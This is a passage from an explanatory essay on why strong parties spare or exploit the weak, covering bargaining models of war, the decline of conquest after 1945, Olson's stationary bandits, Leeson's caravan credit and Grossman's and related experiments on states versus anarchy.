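So far it has made no difference who attacks first. If, in the single-prize example, the strong side wins with probability 0.85 when it attacks first and 0.75 when the weak side does, the strong side needs at least 0.75 of the prize to keep the peace. The weak side would win with probability 0.25 by attacking first, so it needs at least 0.15. The bargaining range now runs from 0.75 to 0.85, half its earlier width. If the two probabilities were 0.95 and 0.65, the strong side would need 0.85 and the weak side 0.25, which add up to more than the whole prize. Some splits would still be better than war for both sides, but under any split at least one side would gain from a surprise attack.

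Mutual fear can cause a war even when a bargaining range remains. In the milder case, suppose the two sides have settled on 0.8 and 0.2. The strong side gets 0.8 if both keep the peace, 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.65 if the weak side attacks first. It does better to attack if it thinks the chance that the weak side will attack is more than one in three, and the weak side's threshold is the same. Each side therefore has to worry about what the other expects it to do, which is Hobbes's "diffidence" again. Fearon thinks that two states that both prefer peace could usually avoid such a war by talking to each other.

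A first-strike advantage works like the shift in power in the two-year example, because a side that waits gives its opponent the chance to strike first. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) accept this account from Powell but think such theories are incomplete because they do not explain how fighting removes the problem that started it. In the worked examples, war settles everything by assumption.

Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about its importance, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thinks the advantage is more likely to matter by narrowing the bargaining range, so that a bluff or a shift in power leads to a war that a wider range would have prevented.

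### Realism and its critics

States have no common authority above them, and realist scholars have emphasized this fact most. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Man, the State, and War* (1959) that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it". In *Theory of International Politics* (1979) he held that even states that want only to survive must rely on themselves, watch how much their rivals gain and combine against whoever becomes too strong. This does not imply that the strong always take from the weak, and Waltz himself remarked that few states die. John Mearsheimer came closer to that claim in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), arguing that great powers can never be sure of one another's intentions, so they look for chances to gain power at their rivals' expense until they dominate their own region. But he expected them to hold back when the likely losses and risks are too high.

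Fearon objects that anarchy by itself explains only why war is possible. If war is costly, a realist still has to explain why the two sides did not reach a bargain that both would have preferred. Anarchy matters when one side would gain by breaking an agreement and nobody can stop it.

Other critics deny that anarchy makes states behave in any one way. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), Hedley Bull argued, much as Locke had, that states can form a society without a government. They share an interest in limiting violence, keeping promises and making possession secure, and they uphold these through diplomacy, law and the balance of power. Bull did not think such a society always helps the weak. He noted that great powers had partitioned Poland in the name of the balance of power, so the rules that preserve the society of states can require sacrificing a member.

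Alexander Wendt went further in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), arguing that states learn from experience whether to treat one another as enemies. British missiles worry Americans much less than Soviet ones did, although both could destroy American cities. A realist can answer that the missiles will remain if a friendly government falls or its intentions change. Neither side can settle this by pointing to anarchy, since there has been no world government in the past two centuries. If states' treatment of the weak has changed a great deal over that period, something other than anarchy must explain the change.

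### States destroyed since 1816

*The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) defines *state death* as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. From 1816 to 1945, a state disappeared every three years on average, although there were only about a third as many states as there are now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently at some point. About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back, and Fazal finds that nationalist resistance is an important predictor of their return.

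These numbers count against the strongest version of the claim. Roughly three-quarters of states avoided a violent death over 130 years in which conquest was a normal tool of policy, and many of them were much weaker than their neighbours. But some may have survived by giving up provinces or paying for peace, as we would expect from the bargaining range, and counts of state death do not include expropriation of this kind.

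Weakness alone does not seem to determine which states die. In *State Death*, Fazal argues that the fate of states has depended largely on political geography and changing norms of conquest, and her statistical tests found only a weak link between a state's power and its survival. States between two rivals were in particular danger. Austria, Prussia and Russia partitioned Poland between 1772 and 1795, and Japan annexed Korea after wars with China and Russia. Even a rival with little use for the country in between has a reason to take it, because it cannot trust the other rival to leave the country alone.

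Recognition mattered too. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab that many Indian leaders took as recognition of their statehood, but never set up diplomatic missions there. Fazal says this omission often preceded an invasion. Her figures for states leave out most peoples whom conquerors never recognised. The political scientist Douglas Lemke has tried to widen the count with data since 1810 on what he calls territorial contenders. These include groups that control territory without outside recognition, such as Somaliland, and rebels who can keep a government out of part of its territory. In a note on Lemke's book, Gleditsch reports that these groups differ from states, but that many propositions about how states emerge and die also apply to them.

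The world has roughly three times as many states as it had before 1945. If power simply accumulated, as it does in Hirshleifer's model when fighting is highly decisive, only a few giant states should remain by now. Cederman, Girardin and colleagues point out in *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State* that the logic by which war leaves ever larger and more powerful survivors does not extend to the twentieth century.

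### Conquest after 1945

The conquest of whole states became rare after the Second World War. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975. Iraq tried to annex Kuwait in 1990, but a coalition led by the United States drove it out. Mark Zacher, in *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001), found that land changed hands in about four in five territorial wars between 1648 and 1945, but in only about three in ten after that. He attributed the decline to a *territorial integrity norm*, the rule that states should not use force to change the borders between them.

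*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), by political scientist Dan Altman, shows that attempts to conquer parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. His later data include 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to New Books Network's summary of his book *Taking Territory* (2026). Before 1945, states that attempted conquest often started a war and tried to occupy large territories. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and hoped to avoid a war.

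Altman calls this method the *fait accompli*. A state takes the land first and leaves its opponent to decide whether to fight for it. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reports his finding that states made 112 such seizures from 1918 to 2016, far more than the number of times they extracted land by threats. The pattern fits Fearon's model, in which the side that moves first can take up to the point where its opponent would rather fight. It also fits the result about slices, since a small seizure gives the victim little reason to start a war. Some states misjudge how much they can take before the opponent fights. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, expecting that Britain would not fight for them, and lost the war that followed.

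Argentina was also the weaker party. Any state that can reach a poorly defended place can occupy it, so the taker is not always the stronger side. Nor does the taker always want the land very much. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the material or ethnic value of disputed land explains little about why states have seized it since 1945. They trace many seizures to officers who need to be seen acting to advance their careers. Fearon's basic model leaves out this motive because it treats each state as a single decision-maker. Powell's article does include a model in which the faction in power chooses a wasteful war because winning would help it stay in power.

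Strong states have also shifted from annexing weaker ones to replacing their governments. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 and installed a friendlier government without claiming any Hungarian land. Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia in 1978, apart from claiming a few disputed islands. Fazal counts the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq as causing violent state deaths, even though the United States wanted to replace their governments and left their borders alone. The decline of annexation is therefore a poor measure of how far strong states have stopped imposing their will on weak ones.

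Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 was a typical modern fait accompli, but its 2022 invasion was an attempt to conquer a whole country. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls the invasion an outlier for that reason, and warns that other powers may be more tempted by conquest if Russia keeps some of the land, especially if other states recognise the transfer. Fazal argued similarly in 2022 that the weak Western response to the annexation of Crimea had probably emboldened Vladimir Putin.

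### Why conquest declined

There are four competing explanations for the decline in large conquests. In terms of the bargaining range, each is a reason why taking land by force has greater drawbacks or smaller benefits for the conqueror than it used to.

The case for the norm begins with governments' public commitments. The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force against the territorial integrity of any state, and Aeon's *How it became wrong for nations to conquer others* says that virtually every government endorses the principle. Many African states inherited borders that they disliked, and few could have defended them against a determined neighbour. Kenya's ambassador told the Security Council in February 2022 that they had agreed to settle for those borders because they "wanted something greater, forged in peace". The small seizures Altman describes are the main difficulty for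 this explanation, since the norm forbids them as clearly as it forbids the conquest of a whole state. The norm may work mostly by making other governments willing to punish violations, in which case it protects a capital much better than an island. Its origins are also disputed. Goettlich's *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (2025) challenges the view that the norm came from the order built after 1945, pointing to restraint from conquest among nineteenth-century imperialists.

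Nuclear weapons plausibly help explain why the great powers have not fought one another for territory. They explain much less about the many states with neither nuclear weapons nor an ally that would use them on their behalf. They also do not prevent small seizures. Britain had nuclear weapons when Argentina took the Falklands, and Pakistan sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir in 1999, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons can also protect a conqueror. Fazal notes that no coalition has gone to war to expel Russia from Ukraine as one did to expel Iraq from Kuwait, and that Russia is far more powerful than Iraq was and has nuclear weapons.

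Trade gives a state access to its neighbour's goods without the expense of conquest. But extensive trade among European powers before 1914 did not stop them from fighting, and trade grew too gradually to account for a sharp change in 1945. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, African and Asian countries that had only commercial treaties with the imperial powers were more likely to lose their independence than countries where those powers had embassies and consulates. A state may gain more from taking over a weak trading partner than from trading with it.

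The backing of a dominant power best fits the timing of the decline in conquest. The United States came out of the Second World War much stronger than its allies, helped write the rule against conquest into the UN Charter and led the coalition that restored Kuwait's independence. To the extent that this backing explains the decline, the period since 1945 is weaker evidence about how states behave without a common authority, because small states had something like one some of the time. But no one stood above the United States, and it has not taken land from Canada or Mexico since 1945, even though no third party could have stopped it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the strong always take, although easy access to both countries' markets left the United States with less to gain from conquest.

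In January 2025 Donald Trump, then president-elect, declined to rule out military force to gain control of Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, an American ally. If the norm against conquest depends mainly on American support, threats like this should weaken it quickly. It should hold up better if most governments follow it because they want their own borders safe.

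## Why a strong party may leave the weak something to live on

In the bargaining models, the prize is the same size whatever the strong side takes, as long as nobody fights. That is roughly true of land but not of a harvest, which people have to grow again every year. They will grow less if they expect someone to take it. This gives a strong party a selfish reason to leave its victims part of what they produce.

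### Roving and stationary bandits

The economist Mancur Olson came to this idea while reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords held much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his subjects heavily but also used his army to suppress bandits. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) asked why, since the bandits soon left while Feng stole continuously.

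Olson argues that a *roving bandit* has no reason to leave anything behind, because the next bandit would take it. Villagers who expect such visits produce little, so there is little to steal. A *stationary bandit* is a ruler who taxes the same people year after year. If he takes only part of their income and keeps other thieves away, they have a reason to work and save. He also has a reason to stop anyone from killing or maiming them, since they all pay him taxes. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1998) concludes that a bandit who can hold a territory gets more by limiting his theft to a known percentage and providing order than by roving.

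### The tax that brings in the most

Suppose a village would produce 100 units a year if nobody taxed it, and produces 100(1 − t) when a ruler takes a fraction t of its output. The ruler then collects 100t(1 − t). A rate of 40% brings in 24 units, 50% brings in 25, and 60% brings in 24. A rate of 100% brings in nothing, because nobody works. So the ruler's best rate is 50%. Output falls to 50 units and the villagers keep 25, a quarter of what they would have had without the tax.

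The villagers keep this much only because they can respond to the tax by working less, so a ruler who could force them to work would have less need to leave them a share. If their output fell more slowly as the tax rose, as 100(1 − t)^¼, the best rate for the ruler would be 80%, which would collect about 53 and leave the villagers about 13.

Olson adds that the ruler will pay for public works if they increase his revenue by more than they cost. At a tax rate of 50%, he gains by building a road that costs 10 and raises output by 30, because he collects 15 of the increase. He won't build a road that costs 10 and raises output by 15, because he would collect only 7.5, even though the village as a whole would gain.

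A ruling group takes less if it earns part of the taxed income. Olson uses this to explain why a democratic majority would tax less than a dictator. If the group earns a third of the village's income and pays the same tax as everyone else, its best rate drops from 50% to 25%. If it earns half, its best rate is zero. But a strong group that can tax only the weak, without discouraging its own members from working, will still choose 50%.

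Power over people is evidently not enough to produce revenue, since not every powerful ruler collects as much as he could. Olson names Bourbon France and Habsburg Spain as states that took as much as they could. But Ma and Rubin (2017), in a paper on imperial China also called *The Paradox of Power*, point out that Qing China raised little tax by western European standards, although the state was much more absolutist and had stronger rights over property and people.

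### How patient the ruler has to be

The 50% rate works only if the villagers believe the ruler will keep to it. Once they have brought in a harvest of 50, he could take all of it instead of half. No court can hold him to his promise, so his only reason to keep it is what he expects to collect in later years.

Let S be what he gets by looting the village now, including its animals and tools, and s what he can get from the place in every later year. If he taxes instead, he gets T every year. His *discount factor*, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a gain next year counts compared with the same gain now. Taxing is worth T + dT + d²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − d). Looting is worth S + ds/(1 − d). Taxing is at least as good when

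d ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies the same condition to AI systems. Suppose looting yields S = 100 at once and s = 5 in each later period, while taxing yields T = 30 every period. Taxing is then worth more to a ruler whose discount factor is above 70/95, or about 0.74. At a discount factor of 0.8, taxing is worth 150 and looting 120, so he taxes. At 0.6, taxing is worth 75 and looting 107.5, so he loots.

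Even a patient ruler may fall below the threshold if he expects to lose power. Suppose he values next year's income at 0.95 of this year's, but has a 25% chance each year of losing the village for good. His effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71, and he loots. If the chance were 20%, he would tax. Olson argues that this gave subjects a selfish reason to wish their king a long life, and to want him to have an heir whose inheritance he cared about. An enemy who threatens a ruler's hold on a territory can therefore make life worse for the people in it.

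Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2021), in *On the Ends of the State*, studied a rebel group in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo that pillaged little while it could collect taxes. The FDLR, a Rwandan group with a reputation for brutality, controlled nearly all of one chiefdom by 2009. It took about $500 a year from each village in poll taxes and only about $83 by pillaging. That year, Congolese and United Nations troops drove the rebels into a nearby forest. The army could stop them from collecting taxes but couldn't guard every village at night, and the rebels came back to pillage the people they had once protected. A member of an armed group told the researchers that "the bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it". The chance that the rebels would pillage one of these villages in a given year rose by 23 percentage points, from 9% before the operation.

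Henn and colleagues found little sign that the rebels were punishing villagers for siding with the army, or that they had begun pillaging more everywhere. But besides shortening the rebels' horizon, the operation left them unable to tax. T in the formula fell to almost nothing, so even a very patient group would have looted. The study is therefore good evidence that the rebels' restraint depended on their tax income, but weaker evidence about patience. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues report in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* that rebels did not turn to plunder where the government negotiated with them instead of attacking them. However, the negotiations damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form.

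How much a bandit can collect in taxes also depends on what he can see. Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, used yearly data from 650 places in eastern Congo to compare coltan with gold. Coltan is bulky and hard to hide. When demand from electronics makers pushed its price from $90 to $590 a kilogram in 2000, armed groups settled at the mines, protected them and taxed the output. Gold is easy to hide, so its output is hard to tax. When its price rose, the groups settled in the villages where the miners' families lived and sold the miners work permits instead.

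Olson expected subjects to be better off under a stationary bandit than under anarchy. Sánchez de la Sierra found that households gained when the bandits came from a local militia or the Congolese army, but not when they came from outside armed groups. This is a problem for the idea that the strong behave alike "whoever the two are". Incentives can explain why outside groups also settled down and taxed, but whether subjects gained seems to have depended partly on who the rulers were.

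### When the taker can do without its victims

The patience condition assumes that the village is worth less to the ruler once he has ruined it, which is a safe assumption if he has no other use for the place. But if he can clear the villagers off and work the land with his own people, earning s = 40 a year after costs while T is still 30, the threshold becomes 70/60, or about 1.17. No discount factor can be that high, so no degree of patience protects the villagers.

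In this case, the taker's patience makes the weaker group's position worse. Expelling the group brings in 70 more than taxing it in the first year and 10 more in every later year. The total advantage of expulsion is worth 80 to a taker with a discount factor of 0.5 and 160 to one with a discount factor of 0.9, because the more patient taker cares more about the later years.

A strong party will tax the weak if it wants their labour, but expel them if it wants their land. At Melos, Athens asked for tribute before it took the land. Settlers on many colonial frontiers wanted farmland and had little use for the people already living on it.

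A ruler's reason for sparing the weak can also disappear during a long peace. A ruler may tax a village for generations because nobody else could farm its hills, then acquire a crop, a machine or a surplus of settlers that raises s above T. This can happen even if the villagers remain as productive and obedient as ever. Patient rulers will see the change coming and have less reason to invest in the villagers' health or skills in the meantime.

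Olson objects to calling even a dictatorship a "predatory state", because he thinks a stationary bandit is more like a rancher who protects and waters his cattle than a wolf that preys on elk. The comparison is apt, but less comforting than Olson makes it sound, because a rancher also decides how many cattle to keep and when to slaughter them, and he may sell the whole herd if wheat becomes more profitable.

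### Survival without secure property

A stationary bandit has reason to preserve his victims' ability to produce for him, but he can do that while enslaving them. Suppose a captive produces 12 units a year and needs 4 to live on, and guarding him uses up 3. The owner gains 5 a year for as long as the captive lives, so he has a reason to feed him, but not to give him anything beyond what keeps him working. If the owner could buy a replacement for less than it costs to keep this captive healthy, he would have no economic reason to keep him alive either.

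Keeping a captive who produced only 6 units would take more than he produced. Olson thinks this is why hunter-gatherers had little or no incentive to keep slaves or subjugate other tribes. But a stronger group could still drive off people who were too poor to exploit if it wanted their hunting grounds.

Settled rule also does not give people the kind of property that Hobbes thought they lacked without a common power. They hold what their ruler finds worthwhile to leave them, and they can lose it when his prospects change. Olson writes that no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers in history has always respected its subjects' property and contracts.

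### Leaving for another ruler

People with somewhere else to go can limit what a ruler takes. If a neighbouring ruler takes 30% of a family's income, and moving would cost the family the equivalent of another 10% every year, its present ruler can take about 40% before the family would be better off leaving. A ruler who notices taxpayers leaving has a reason to take less, even if he is neither kind nor far-sighted.

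Sánchez de la Sierra describes the NDC-R, a Congolese armed group with mortars and some 2,000 assault rifles that controlled 108 villages and taxed 38,480 adults. Even with these weapons, the group had to consider what people would pay elsewhere, so it set its 10% tax on business turnover to compete with the government's rate.

The threat of leaving protects the weak only if they can move and the strong are tied to a place. Merchants with portable goods can avoid a city that robs them, but farmers can't take their fields with them. Rulers can also make leaving harder by agreeing not to accept one another's runaways, or by tying people to the land, as they did under serfdom.

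Competition can also tempt a ruler to loot. In the earlier example, if competition cut his annual tax income from 30 to 20, the lowest discount factor at which he would prefer taxing to looting would rise from about 0.74 to 0.84. A ruler with a discount factor of 0.8 would then switch from taxing his subjects to seizing everything before they could leave. Exit therefore works best for people who can leave with their possessions before he acts.

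### Producing little until paid

Some victims cannot leave, and the people who threaten them are passing through, so they have little of a settled ruler's interest in leaving their victims something to live on. Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, argues that villagers in late nineteenth-century west central Africa found another way to protect themselves. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, came inland to collect ivory, beeswax and wild rubber for export. They controlled the supply of guns, and they could plunder a village and escape to the coast.

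Suppose a caravan can earn 10 by staying at home, 20 by trading for a full stock of goods, 30 by plundering a full stock and 5 by plundering a nearly empty village. If the villagers build up a full stock, the caravan will plunder it. If they produce only enough to live on, the caravan will stay at home, and the villagers will be safe but poor.

Credit gives them a better option. The villagers keep their stores low, and the caravan pays in advance for goods, such as ivory, that the villagers will collect later. The caravan can't steal what the villagers haven't yet collected. The trade will be worth 20 to the caravan when the goods arrive, so it prefers lending to staying at home if its discount factor over the wait is above 0.5. The villagers usually took payment in alcohol, tobacco or cloth, which they used up before anyone could take it back. They also dragged out repayment, so they had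 little on hand at any time.

This reverses the usual commitment problem. The weak side's promise to repay is credible because the strong side can come back and punish default. Debt also gives the villagers some protection, because the lenders need them alive and have a reason to keep other raiders away.

Leeson's evidence comes from the reports of about 20 European travellers. One, a trader, wrote that anyone who hoped to succeed in the region had to give credit, and another described waits of months or years for repayment. Legitimate exports from Angola reached nearly $4 million a year by the end of the century, so the threat of plunder did not prevent trade. The reports rarely mention credit before about 1850 but often do afterwards, when ivory, rubber and wax were replacing slaves as the main exports. Leeson thinks this timing supports his theory, since credit can keep rubber, but not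 people, out of a raider's reach.

Another, simpler explanation for the timing is that rubber and ivory take months to collect, and poor producers may need payment in advance whether or not anyone threatens them. Some of the travellers' remarks do support Leeson's picture of villagers with real bargaining power. One man complained that they wanted more for their goods than he could afford. But the travellers did not survey villages systematically, and they could not have recorded dealings with villages that raiders had already wiped out.

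Villages whose wealth was in slaves and livestock could not hide it by producing less. Leeson argues that they demanded tribute from caravans that wanted to trade, to offset what they lost to caravans that came to rob. If such a village held 15 units' worth of people and animals, a caravan would prefer lending over plundering only if its discount factor were above 0.75. A caravan with a discount factor of 0.9 would value the trade at 18, which is 3 more than the plunder, so it would pay up to 3 for permission to trade. A caravan that meant to plunder would pay nothing, and the village could not stop it.

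Even trade on credit could end in seizure. The explorer David Livingstone recorded that when a chief could not pay his debt, the trader took ten men and ten goats to settle it.

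## Guards, alliances and the making of an enforcer

The villages in Leeson's account each faced the caravans alone. Weak parties can also combine, and together they may be stronger than the party that threatens them.

### Combining against the strongest

Suppose three groups fight over a prize, one with 50 units of fighting effort and the others with 30 each. In Hirshleifer's formula, with decisiveness (m) set to 2, the strongest group gets 58% of the prize if all three fight separately, and the others get 21% each. If the two weaker groups fight as a single force of 60, the strongest group's share falls to 41% and the allies have 59% to divide.

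If m were 1, the alliance would gain them nothing, because their 60 units would win the same share together as apart. Smith, Skarbek and Wilson (2009) report in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* that Skaperdas similarly found that alliances form when pooled forces achieve more than they would separately. Allies also have to share what they win. If the two in the example fought over their 59% and destroyed three-tenths of it, each would end up slightly worse off than if they had not allied.

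Realists expect states to combine like this against whichever of them grows too strong, and call the result a *balance of power*. European coalitions eventually defeated Napoleon. But each state would prefer to leave the resisting to the others, and the strongest state can offer some of them a separate peace. The Chinese state of Qin conquered its last six rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BC. William Wohlforth and colleagues examined eight international systems over more than 2,000 years in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007) and found no general tendency towards balance.

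The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thought that coalitions work better inside small groups. In a survey of 48 small-scale societies, he found that people checked would-be dominators by mocking, disobeying or deserting them, and in extreme cases by killing them. He called this a *reverse dominance hierarchy*, because the many dominate the few who want to dominate them. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he argued that foragers have lived this way for a very long time. Richard Lee, who studied the !Kung of the Kalahari, recorded one such killing. A community ambushed a man who had already killed others. All the men shot him with poisoned arrows, and after he died the women joined in stabbing the body, so everyone shared the responsibility.

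This method depends on conditions that are often missing between groups. Members of a band see one another every day, can talk about a bully behind his back, and together can kill even the strongest man. The coalition also protects only its own members, so a band that controls its own bullies may still raid its neighbours.

### When a majority robs a minority

Coalitions can form against parties other than the strongest. Suppose three equally strong groups hold 100 units between them, and any two can overpower the third. Two of them can take everything and keep 50 each. The loser can then offer one of the winners 60 to change sides, and the group left out can make its own offer. No division is safe, because whenever one group holds something, the other two can both gain by combining to take it.

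A group now in the minority therefore has some protection if others might later need it as an ally. But if nobody would ally with a minority, perhaps because of its religion or language, the majority can rob it year after year.

An alliance can also subject its members to the domination they joined it to avoid. After the Persian Wars, many Greek cities joined a league under Athens and contributed ships or money for their common defence. When Naxos tried to leave, Athens besieged it and forced it back in. By the time of the expedition to Melos, the league had become the empire that the Athenian envoys were defending.

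### How a strong party can become an enforcer

In *The Emergence of Enforcement*, Anderlini, Felli and Piccione (2024) ask how an enforcer could arise among unequal parties who have no agreement with one another. As in Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle model, the strong can take from the weak, but here stealing is costly, and each extra unit costs more to steal than the last.

The paper's numerical example has two parties, called a lord and a farmer here to make it easier to follow. Each has 100 units and would have 110 if they cooperated, for instance by trading. If the lord arms himself instead, his best plan is to take 80 from the farmer at a cost of 60. That leaves him with 120 and the farmer with 20, so he prefers robbery to trade. The paper gives the cost as 40 in one place and 60 in another. Its formula implies 60, but the lord prefers robbery either way.

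The model then adds a ruler who is stronger than both. His costs rise in the same way, so he also takes 80 in total. If the lord and the farmer trade, he can take 40 from each, and they keep 70 each. If the lord robs the farmer, the ruler changes his target, because the model assumes that goods are cheaper to steal from someone who has stolen them. He now takes 120, all from the lord, who is left with 100 + 80 − 60 − 120 = 0. The lord therefore leaves the farmer alone. The ruler has not promised anyone justice and protects the farmer only because a robber is a more profitable target than a trader.

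The ruler's arrival leaves the farmer with 70 instead of 20 and the lord with 70 instead of 120. Counting the ruler's net gain of 20, the total rises from 140 to 160, and the extra 20 comes from the trade between the farmer and the lord.

When there are more subjects, each one loses less, because the ruler still takes only 80 in total. Forty peaceful subjects would lose 2 each. Anderlini and colleagues prove that with enough people, there is always an equilibrium in which only the ruler steals, however the people below him are ranked. But the ruler stops at 80 because he would lose more than he gained by taking more. If he could collect from everyone at little loss to himself, he would have no reason to stop there.

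The result also depends on stolen goods being easy to steal again, which is plausible for grain or cattle but not for food that spoils quickly. Anderlini and colleagues cite research by Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, who found that growing cereals led societies to develop complex hierarchies, while productive land by itself did not. But a successful robber could also spend his loot on guards and walls, which would make him harder to rob. Anderlini and colleagues leave this out of the model because, they argue, elaborate defences come later, once a society has some order to support them.

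The same people can also end up in general robbery. Suppose the ruler has 20 lords under him, each with one farmer in his power. If all the lords rob their farmers, the ruler takes 120 in total, or only 6 from each lord. Each lord ends up with 114, but would have 110 if he gave up robbery, so none of them stops. If they are all peaceful, the ruler takes 2 from everyone and each lord keeps 108. A lord who then started robbing alone would lose everything, because the ruler would take the full 120 from him.

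Anderlini and colleagues call general robbery a coordination failure. With these numbers, though, only the farmers are worse off, with 20 instead of 108. Each lord gains 6, and the ruler's net gain rises from 20 to 45. So the peace would end if the lords agreed to start robbing together, and the ruler would have no reason to prevent such an agreement. General robbery needs many lords at the same level. When everyone is in a single chain of command, at most two people steal, because a robber in the middle of the chain would lose more to the person above him than he took from the person below.

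### Whether a king is better than anarchy

An enforcer strong enough to stop others from stealing is also strong enough to steal. In the First Book of Samuel, the people of Israel ask for a king to judge them and fight their battles, and the prophet warns that a king will tax them heavily for his own purposes. In *Make us a king*, Grossman (2002) used a formal model to examine when they would be right to want a king anyway.

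In his model, many identical people each choose whether to live by producing or by robbing producers. Producers divide their resources between production and guarding, and the fraction of their output that they keep is

k = 1 / (1 + θR/G)

R is the number of robbers per producer, G is the amount a producer puts into guarding for each unit he puts into production, and θ (theta) measures how effective robbers are. A producer who takes the number of robbers as given does best by setting G equal to the square root of θR. People switch between producing and robbing until they do equally well at either, which happens when G equals θ. Both conditions hold only when R and G both equal θ.

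If everyone starts with 100 units and θ is 1, there is one robber for every producer. Each producer puts 50 into guarding, makes 50 and loses half of it, so producers and robbers all end up with 25.

Producers could all do better if each guarded slightly more, because robbers would then earn less than producers and would take up production themselves. But no producer has a reason to guard more on his own, since one person's guards have almost no effect on how many people become robbers. A state that acts for the producers can solve this by making everyone spend slightly more than 50 on guarding. Robbery then stops, and everyone keeps almost 50.

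A king who wants the most for himself also stops all robbery, because robbers pay no tax. But his taxes make honest work less attractive, so he needs many more guards to keep his taxpayers from turning to robbery. When θ is 1, about 71 of each producer's 100 units go to guarding and 17 to the king. The producer keeps 12, less than half of what he would have under anarchy.

| Effectiveness of robbers (θ) | Share of people who rob under anarchy | Everyone's income under anarchy | Producer's income under a state that serves producers | Producer's income under a self-serving king | King's income per producer |
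|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 64 | 80 | 17 | 38 |
| 1 | 50% | 25 | 50 | 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 80% | 4 | 20 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.8 | 9 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

Grossman's equations imply that producers are better off under the king than under anarchy only if θ is above about 3.02. At that point, three out of four people would be robbers without him. Olson expected subjects to prefer a stationary bandit to anarchy, but in Grossman's model this is true only if anarchy is extremely bad.

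The king takes less when robbers are more effective because producers then have a better alternative to paying his taxes. As θ approaches zero, this alternative disappears and he takes everything. Real subjects can also limit a king by working less, hiding their income or deposing him, and Grossman notes that these limits would make a king more likely to improve on anarchy. So would any useful public works the king paid for. Moselle and Polak, whose related model Grossman discusses, found that producers gain from a self-serving state only if its power to harm robbers is neither too small nor too large.

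Grossman left war between societies out of the model, but he thought such wars explained why states are nearly universal. A society with a state can raise an army and conquer one that has none. Each society therefore does better to form a state, whatever the others do, even if the average person would be better off in a world without states. If he is right, the spread of states doesn't show that their subjects gained from them.

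Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, tested a version of this model on University of Pittsburgh students. In three sessions, ten students chose whether to be producers or predators in each of 30 rounds, and producers also chose how much of their time to spend on defence. With θ set at 3.4, the theory predicts seven predators and three producers, who spend 70% of their time on defence. In three other sessions, an eleventh student acted as the government and set the level of defence for all producers. The theory predicts the government will choose 80%, just enough to make predation unprofitable.

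Without a government, the groups came fairly close to the prediction. In the last ten rounds they averaged slightly more than seven predators, and producers spent 56% of their time on defence. One group defended itself much less, and in two rounds all ten of its members chose to be predators, so there was nothing to steal. With a government, groups averaged only 0.57 predators in the last ten rounds, and defence averaged 79%. All three students who played the government sometimes lowered defence to 70%, hoping that everyone would keep producing and earn more, but they had little success.

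The government earned the same as a producer, so it had no reason to exploit the producers. The experiment therefore supports Grossman's claim that compulsory guarding can be better than anarchy, but it doesn't test his case of a self-serving king. With θ at 3.4, his formulas imply that such a king would leave producers only about 10% better off than under anarchy, while a ruler who served them would more than quadruple their income.

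Wilson's *Competition or Collusion* reports an experiment closer to the case of self-serving protectors, in which elites could extract tribute from peasants. The elites fought one another much more when they had greater access to peasants, but took markedly more tribute when their access was limited. Competition among protectors may reduce the tribute they take, but in this experiment it came with more violence.

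### Protection without a ruler

*Security of Property as a Public Good* (Campos-Ortiz, Putterman and colleagues, 2012) studied whether people can organise their own protection. The experiment put 555 students in Austria, Mexico, Mongolia, South Korea and the United States into groups of five. In each of 24 periods, every student divided ten effort tokens among producing wealth, stealing from others and protecting their own. A student who put all ten into production made 70 units. Each token spent on stealing took 10 units from another player if the theft succeeded, and each token spent on private protection lowered a thief's chance of success by 10 percentage points. In theory, selfish players would spend three tokens on production and seven on theft, and earn 39 units.

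The students stole much less than that. When they could only protect themselves privately, they spent an average of 4.3 tokens on production, 2.9 on theft and 2.9 on protection, and earned 46.6. In a second version, they could also contribute to a common fund that protected everyone. Each token in the fund reduced a thief's chance of success against any member by 6 percentage points. The fund was the better way to protect the group, but each student did better by letting the others contribute. Contributions started at 1.5 tokens per person but soon fell, and averaged 0.4 over the whole experiment. Earnings rose only to about 50. Bruner and Boyce (2013), in *Voluntary Contributions to Property Rights*, found no voluntary contributions in a similar test unless people could commit in advance.

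In a third version, groups could vote to make contributions compulsory. If a majority agreed, all five members had to contribute the median of the amounts proposed. Groups that set the contribution at two or three tokens earned nearly 59 per period, out of a possible 64. But a majority chose compulsion in only 64% of the votes, and some groups then set the contribution too low.

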